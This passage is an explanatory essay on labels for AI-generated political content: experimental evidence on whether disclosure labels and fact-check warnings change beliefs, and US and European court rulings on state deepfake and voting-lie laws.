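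Labels seem to have very little effect on how people respond to written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who got a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of the message's accuracy, or willingness to share it.

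The experiment can't rule out a modest effect from labels. If changes of opinion typically varied by about 20 points from person to person, a study with about 530 people in each group would reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more. A label could have reduced persuasion by a quarter without the experiment detecting it.

These findings are compatible. A picture persuades because people take it as a record of something that happened, and a "made with AI" label undermines that belief. The strength of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it. Labels should therefore have the most effect on deepfakes, where most state laws require them, and the least on the chatbot conversations and written pitches that now look like the more persuasive uses of AI.

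Even with deepfakes, warnings only partly work. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who were warned, and accepted that the video was fake, still let it influence their judgment of the person's guilt. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise AI in campaign advertisements may still absorb the misinformation. If the supporter had labelled the hospital video, some voters might still have believed there was a plan to close the hospital, even though they knew the footage was fake.

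An AI label describes only how footage was made, so it doesn't contradict false claims in an advertisement. In 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement that imagined a disastrous second Biden term and was marked "Built entirely with AI imagery". The notice was accurate, but it didn't help viewers judge the predictions.

### Messages that carry no label

Once some fakes carry labels, people may take a missing label as a sign that a message is genuine, and they would be partly right. Suppose 20 of every 100 convincing campaign videos are fake, so a viewer should be 80 per cent confident that any one of them is real. If half the fakes now carry a label, 80 real videos and 10 fakes remain unlabelled, and confidence in an unlabelled video should rise to 89 per cent. Voters as a whole are better informed, but the ten unlabelled fakes are more believable than before, and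 they probably come from the people most determined to deceive. Voters who wrongly assume that everyone obeys the law will trust those ten completely.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings and called it the implied truth effect. In one experiment, 1,568 Americans said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for false headlines with a warning but rose to 36.2 per cent for those without.

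On those numbers, a warning prevents 13.7 shares per hundred and a missing warning adds 6.4, so warnings reduce total sharing only if they reach about 32 per cent of false headlines. That threshold would shift with the share of headlines that carry warnings, and it doesn't apply directly to AI labels, which don't mark anything as false. The experiment still gives a reason to worry about a rule that many senders ignore. Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified stopped people from treating a missing warning as a sign of truth. Signed records of where a genuine recording came from might do the same for campaign videos.

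### Who pays for an honest label

Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed more than 1,000 people advertisements by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. The disclaimers generally hurt the candidate who made the advertisement, whether the use of AI was deceptive or harmless. In attack advertisements, they hurt the attacker more than the target. This is encouraging if the attacker is lying, but disclaimers can also hurt candidates who use AI for something harmless, such as drawing a sunrise.

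Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments, mostly about work, in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. They trusted the person even less if somebody else revealed it.

A campaign that cares only about winning can compare the two costs. Let d be what it loses by adding a label, e what it loses if someone exposes an unlabelled fake, F the fine and q the chance of exposure. It adds the label only if

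d < q × (e + F)

Suppose a campaign would lose 400 votes by labelling an ad and 600 if it were exposed for leaving the label off. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 adds the equivalent of about 100 votes, at the $100 per voter reported earlier for persuasion by traditional methods, which brings the loss from exposure to about 700. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is only 70 votes, so the campaign omits the label. The chance would have to exceed 57 per cent before labelling became the better choice. An anonymous supporter with no reputation and no intention of paying a fine has even less to lose.

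Fear of the public's reaction restrained some campaigns. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that they were wary of generative AI because they expected voters and the media to respond badly. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images has been "a really normalizing force". If voters stop minding AI, labels will hurt honest candidates less, but they will also do less to discourage deceptive ones.

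### Saying that a message is false, or who paid for it

Labels that call a message false work better. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 participants and found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by 24.7 per cent. Belief fell by 12.9 per cent even among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers.

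But somebody first has to find out what is false. The maker of the hospital video knows at once that AI produced it, while a fact-checker has to reach the candidate, look for the original event and publish before the four days are up. Most messages in a county race will never be fact-checked. An AI label is weaker, but it can appear from the first minute if the sender cooperates or the generator adds it automatically.

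Naming the sponsor helps voters in a different way. In a 2015 experiment by Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, attack advertisements from unfamiliar groups worked better than the same advertisements from a candidate, apparently because viewers found the groups more credible. Telling viewers who the groups' donors were removed the advantage. Sponsor labels also apply to every advertisement, however it was made, so they don't penalise AI or miss a lie filmed with actors. But they wouldn't help with the Blakeman video, which named its sponsor throughout.

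Pennsylvania's new law requires labels on misleading AI advertisements for commercial products, with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc 2026, in *Pennsylvania AI ads law*). WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at 'AI slop' in advertisements* (2026) reports that it is still unclear what advertisers must disclose and who is responsible. As with New York's law on synthetic performers, a label alone would not correct a false claim about the product.

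### A trial on real feeds

Most of these experiments asked people what they believed or would share just moments after they saw a message. A platform could run a better test during a campaign, in states that don't require labels. It would randomly assign users to feeds in which none, a third or nearly all of the known AI fakes carried an AI label, and give another group fact-checkers' warnings instead. The test would use only fakes that were already circulating. A week later, researchers would ask users what they believed about the events shown, including some shown in genuine recordings, and then correct any false beliefs.

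If 40 per cent of people normally believe a fake, the researchers would need about 9,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 38 per cent. Platforms have enough users for that. The group with a third of the fakes labelled matters most, because it resembles what voters saw in 2026. If belief in the unlabelled fakes rose enough to outweigh the benefit of the labels, a rule that most senders ignored would be worse than none. If belief in the fakes fell overall and belief in the genuine recordings did not, the labels would be worth having even if many senders ignored the rule.

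An election board could test compliance separately by telling randomly chosen campaigns that it would check all their advertisements. About 100 campaigns in each group would be enough to detect a rise in labelling from 31 to 50 per cent, provided the researchers counted only advertisements that the law covers.

### Labels as a record

Disclosure labels can help investigators even when they don't change voters' minds. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, Washington and Colorado both require a label in the file's metadata as well as on the screen. Part of the record may therefore survive even when nobody reads the caption. A campaign that has labelled a video also can't easily claim later that the footage is genuine.

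Researchers benefit too, since the Wesleyan team found AI advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers. But senders label their own advertisements, so the labelled ones come mostly from honest senders. A study of only labelled advertisements would have missed more than two-thirds of those on the September list, as well as any unlabelled fakes that the researchers failed to spot.

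## Which rules survive the legal protection of speech?

In the United States, a rule against deceptive messages must also survive the First Amendment, which bars governments from abridging freedom of speech. Courts readily let governments punish the seller who describes a plastic watch case as silicone, but they have blocked several state laws that could have covered the hospital video.

### How strictly courts review a rule

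In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertisements promoting electricity use, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A state can therefore ban the silicone claim without first showing that refunds or bad reviews would fail to solve the problem. To restrict truthful advertising, a state needs a substantial reason, and the restriction must directly serve that reason and go no further than necessary.

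Courts are more lenient when a state only makes advertisers disclose facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so, because the disclosure was factual and uncontroversial, helped to prevent deception and wasn't too burdensome. A label can be too burdensome just because of its size. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have filled 20 per cent of each advertisement for sugary drinks. New York's label for AI-generated models would probably pass, since it states one plain fact and can be short.

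Political speech gets much more protection, even when it is false. The main case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the law, four under the most demanding standard of review and two under a milder one. The government can still punish fraud and defamation, because those lies do a specific, recognised harm to someone.

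Lower courts have since applied strict scrutiny to laws on false political speech. A state must show a compelling reason for the law and prove that no rule restricting less speech would achieve the same thing. The state therefore loses when the evidence is unclear, and researchers don't yet know how many votes a deepfake typically moves or how many a correction wins back.

### California, Hawaii and Montana

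California's AB 2839 banned realistic fake recordings that were "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and it let anyone who received one sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled the law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

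Mendez found that the law punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not fakes that might help one. On his reading, a fake video of a candidate promising to close the hospital could be illegal, while one of her promising to save it would be lawful. The law also punished fakes that were only likely to cause harm. It exempted parody only if it carried a disclaimer, which would often have filled the whole screen and, Mendez said, "would kill the joke".

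He also found the law too vague, because the same fake can attract some voters and repel others. The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could ban demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote, or falsehoods that actually interfere with voting. It could also allow only candidates who had suffered real harm to sue. In July, Fortune (2026) still described California's law as blocked.

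A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down because of Section 230, without addressing the free-speech arguments, according to The Washington Stand. California can't easily solve this problem by redrafting the law, since only Congress can change Section 230, but it might still be able to regulate advertisements that a platform's own AI tools help to create.

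Hawaii's Act 191 avoided one of California's mistakes by covering fakes that helped candidates as well as fakes that hurt them. It prohibited people from distributing deceptive fakes in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Dawn O'Brien, one of the people who challenged the law, wanted to post an AI-made picture of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

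In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down anyway, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for the 2026 campaign. The judge objected that it punished a risk of harm instead of actual harm. The state's lawyers had conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. Hawaii had also failed to show that its existing laws were inadequate. The state already bans knowingly false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and candidates can already sue for defamation.

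Experts in the Hawaii case disagreed about whether corrections could keep up with deepfakes. The judge found that corrections appeared to be a workable alternative, and that the state couldn't restrict speech instead of educating voters just because education cost more. For a fake that appears four days before a vote, this is the least convincing part of the ruling. In the earlier example, most people who believed the hospital video still believed it after a correction, and a general course on spotting deepfakes wouldn't tell them whether that particular recording was real. But a state has to prove in court that corrections and education wouldn't be enough. An experiment that sent corrections to randomly chosen precincts would give much better evidence than two experts who disagree.

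Montana's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on certain deepfakes in the 60 days before voting. It covers deepfakes that depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of that candidate or party or otherwise deceive a voter, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports. Former legislator Dan Bartel coordinates advertising for a political committee that had mailed out doctored pictures of candidates. According to the committee's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some pictures showed candidates holding pride flags, and one showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump to criticise support for a higher fuel tax.

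Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the regulator dismissed the complaints on 20 August because the pictures were "humorous or outlandish" enough to qualify for the law's satire exemption. One complaint dated from April, so the committee had spent four months, including the primary, not knowing whether its flyers were legal. A satire exemption protects speakers much less when they have to wait that long for a ruling.

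Judge Susan Watters let the lawsuit continue and on 16 September blocked Montana from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee. She found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's summary of the case. Montana could delete the words about injuring a reputation and keep the part about deceiving voters. That would remove the clearest bias against criticism, but the Hawaii ruling suggests the law might still fail. Louisiana's law may also be vulnerable, because its penalty for an unlabelled advertisement depends on a very similar intent. The Montana ruling doesn't bind courts in Louisiana, but a challenger there could make the same argument.

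### Two Minnesota laws

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes is still in force, mainly because no court has ruled on whether it violates free speech. It applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period, according to FindLaw. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it for Mary Franson, a state legislator, because she had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The court also held that a political commentator had no standing, or legal right to sue (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026)).

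X Corp., which owns the social network X, has had similar trouble. A judge ruled in December 2025 that it had no standing to bring its Section 230 claim. In September 2026 Minnesota asked the court to dismiss X's amended challenge, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The state's best defence for now may be that it has hardly used the law. The law covers deepfakes made to injure a candidate or influence an election, so a judge who followed the Montana and Hawaii rulings would probably reject it. A narrower version could require actual harm and limit lawsuits to the candidate shown.

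Minnesota also bans lies about voting. In the 60 days before an election, people may not spread information they know is materially false if they intend it to stop someone from voting. This is close to the kind of law Mendez recommended to California. But in August 2026 the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the Minnesota Voters Alliance.

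The Minnesota Voters Alliance tells people that felons who have left prison but are still under supervision can't vote. A state law lets them vote, but the Alliance argues that the state constitution forbids it. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for the court that the government could not endorse one side of this dispute and make it a crime to argue the other. The trial judge had concluded that the law restricting such statements didn't apply to the Alliance, because the group believes what it says. But one county had already filed a claim against the Alliance under that law, so the threat was not imaginary.

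A narrower law might cover only facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as the date of the election. Under Stras's reasoning, even a ban on deliberate lies about the date would face strict scrutiny. He wrote that free speech has no traditional exception for lies about voting, although it has one for fraud, in which a victim acts on the lie and is harmed. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Stras read this as allowing such bans only when they otherwise satisfy the First Amendment.

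He also thought Minnesota had a better option, since it has contact details for every felon under supervision and could tell them their rights. That argument is strong in this case but weak when a false polling date reaches unknown voters the night before an election. Requiring proof that someone relied on the lie and missed the vote would make the law more like fraud law, but no one could enforce it until the damage was done.

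The ruling makes it harder to get the remedy that would help the candidate most, a court order taking down the hospital video before polling day. Minnesota's law allowed courts to stop a message if there was a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation. Stras called this a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. American courts trust such orders less than any other remedy, and Stras noted that even a temporary one could last until the election was over.

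A federal prosecution over a lie about voting also left the constitutional question open. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The trial judge rejected his free-speech defence, but in July 2025 an appeals court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy.

| Law | Position after the latest ruling | What a narrower law might keep |
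|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Permanently blocked for the people who sued | Lies about when, where and how to vote |
| California AB 2655 | Struck down under Section 230 | Duties for content a platform helps to create |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down | Knowing falsehoods that do actual harm |
| Montana deepfake law | Blocked for Bartel and his committee while the case continues | Deception of voters, without the wording on reputation |
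| Minnesota deepfake ban | In force, with X's challenge pending | Suits by candidates who suffer actual harm |
| Minnesota ban on lies about voting | Blocked only for the Alliance and its members while the case continues | Undisputed facts, such as the election date |

Several of these orders protect only the people who sued. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to block a policy for everyone, and both the Montana and Minnesota orders cited that decision. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) points out that any other group in Minnesota would have needed its own lawsuit before the election. As a result, an ordinary person without lawyers still risks prosecution for posting a message that a group protected by an order can post freely, even though a court has found the law probably unconstitutional.

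### Making developers disclose facts

Rules for developers raise a different question, because selling an AI model is commerce even if customers use the model for politics. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and in July 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision. The state argued that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

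If California wins because the court sees the required disclosure as ordinary and factual, a duty to mark AI-generated images should be fairly safe too. If the court applies strict scrutiny, many other duties on developers would be in doubt.

In a similar dispute about climate reporting, the same court blocked a California law on climate-related financial risks in November 2025 but let a law on corporate climate data proceed during the appeal (King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026)). At a hearing in January, the judges asked where standard factual reporting ends and narrative that depends on a company's judgement begins (FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*). A state that wants to know about persuasion should probably ask for numbers, because a developer's error rate on a fixed test looks like standard data, while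 an essay on how manipulative its model might be looks much more like a narrative.

### Is AI output anyone's speech?

Mendez treated AI-generated parodies as the speech of the people who made them. That seems right when someone writes a prompt, chooses a video and posts it, but less clearly right when a chatbot writes a different message to each voter and nobody reads the messages before they are sent.

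In the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, the trial judge said in 2025 that she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which could protect a lot of AI output even if there is no human speaker. A campaign's chatbot is an easier case. Courts would probably treat its messages as the campaign's own speech, because the campaign decides which candidate it promotes.

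Another xAI lawsuit may clarify which rules survive. xAI argues that Minnesota's law against apps and websites that create fake sexual images of real people violates the First Amendment. A federal appeals court put the law on hold in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The pause is temporary and doesn't settle the limits of regulation. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that courts will have to work those out in cases like this one.

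### Europe weighs speech against other interests

The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it for listed purposes, such as protecting other people's reputation or rights. A restriction must have a clear basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". Judges mainly ask whether it is proportionate and don't usually make the government prove that no milder rule would work. This leaves more room for EU rules that require deepfakes to be labelled and political sponsors to be identified.

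Courts in some European countries can also act fast enough to affect an election. In Poland, a candidate can ask a court to rule within 24 hours on false campaign material, which would leave three days to publicise a ruling on the hospital video. In France, judges can order platforms within 48 hours to stop the spread of false information. This power applies only before national votes, and only to obviously false information that someone is spreading deliberately, artificially and on a massive scale, so it wouldn't cover one supporter's post about a county race.

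British courts can even cancel an election result. In 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament who had won by 103 votes, because he had knowingly made false statements about a rival's personal character or conduct. That law might not cover the hospital video, since closing a hospital is a political position.

The European Court of Human Rights has rejected some of these restrictions. In 2005 it ruled for Sergey Salov, whom Ukraine had convicted after he passed on a false report, during an election campaign, that the president had died. Under the 24-hour procedure, a judge with one day to decide can easily mistake a harsh opinion for a false statement of fact. In 2019 the court found that Polish courts had used this procedure unfairly against a local candidate who had criticised officials.

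### The rules most likely to last

Among American marketing rules, bans on false product claims and fake reviews are the most likely to survive a free-speech challenge. Short factual labels and identity checks on sellers should also survive if they aren't too burdensome.

Of the advance rules for political messages, sponsor labels are the most likely to survive a legal challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld them for political advertisements by eight votes to one. But in 1995 it had protected Margaret McIntyre, who handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, so a state probably can't make an unpaid supporter sign a post. Platforms and publishers also have some protection. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements they ran online.

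Narrow rules against impersonation are also fairly secure. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* accepted laws against posing as a government official, and the FCC punished the Biden robocall partly for its false caller ID. A ban on faking an official statement from a rival's campaign has a better chance of surviving than a ban on every realistic fake. Laws against lying about polling times and places are still worth having, but they should cover only deliberate lies about undisputed facts. After the Minnesota ruling, even laws that narrow are legally uncertain in seven states.

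Maryland's new deepfake ban comes closer than California's did to what the judges wanted, because it requires knowledge or recklessness and a link to harm. Its weak point is that the harm need only be intended.

The candidate in the hospital video can still sue for defamation. The Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that an invented quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning of what someone said, and the supporter knew that the candidate never made the promise. But she would probably win too late to affect the vote. An official correction before the vote is much easier to defend legally than an order to remove the video, because it doesn't silence anyone. Maryland already publishes corrections about how and when to vote. Correcting claims about candidates as well would be faster than any lawsuit, but an official who may favour one of the candidates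 would have to decide what was true.
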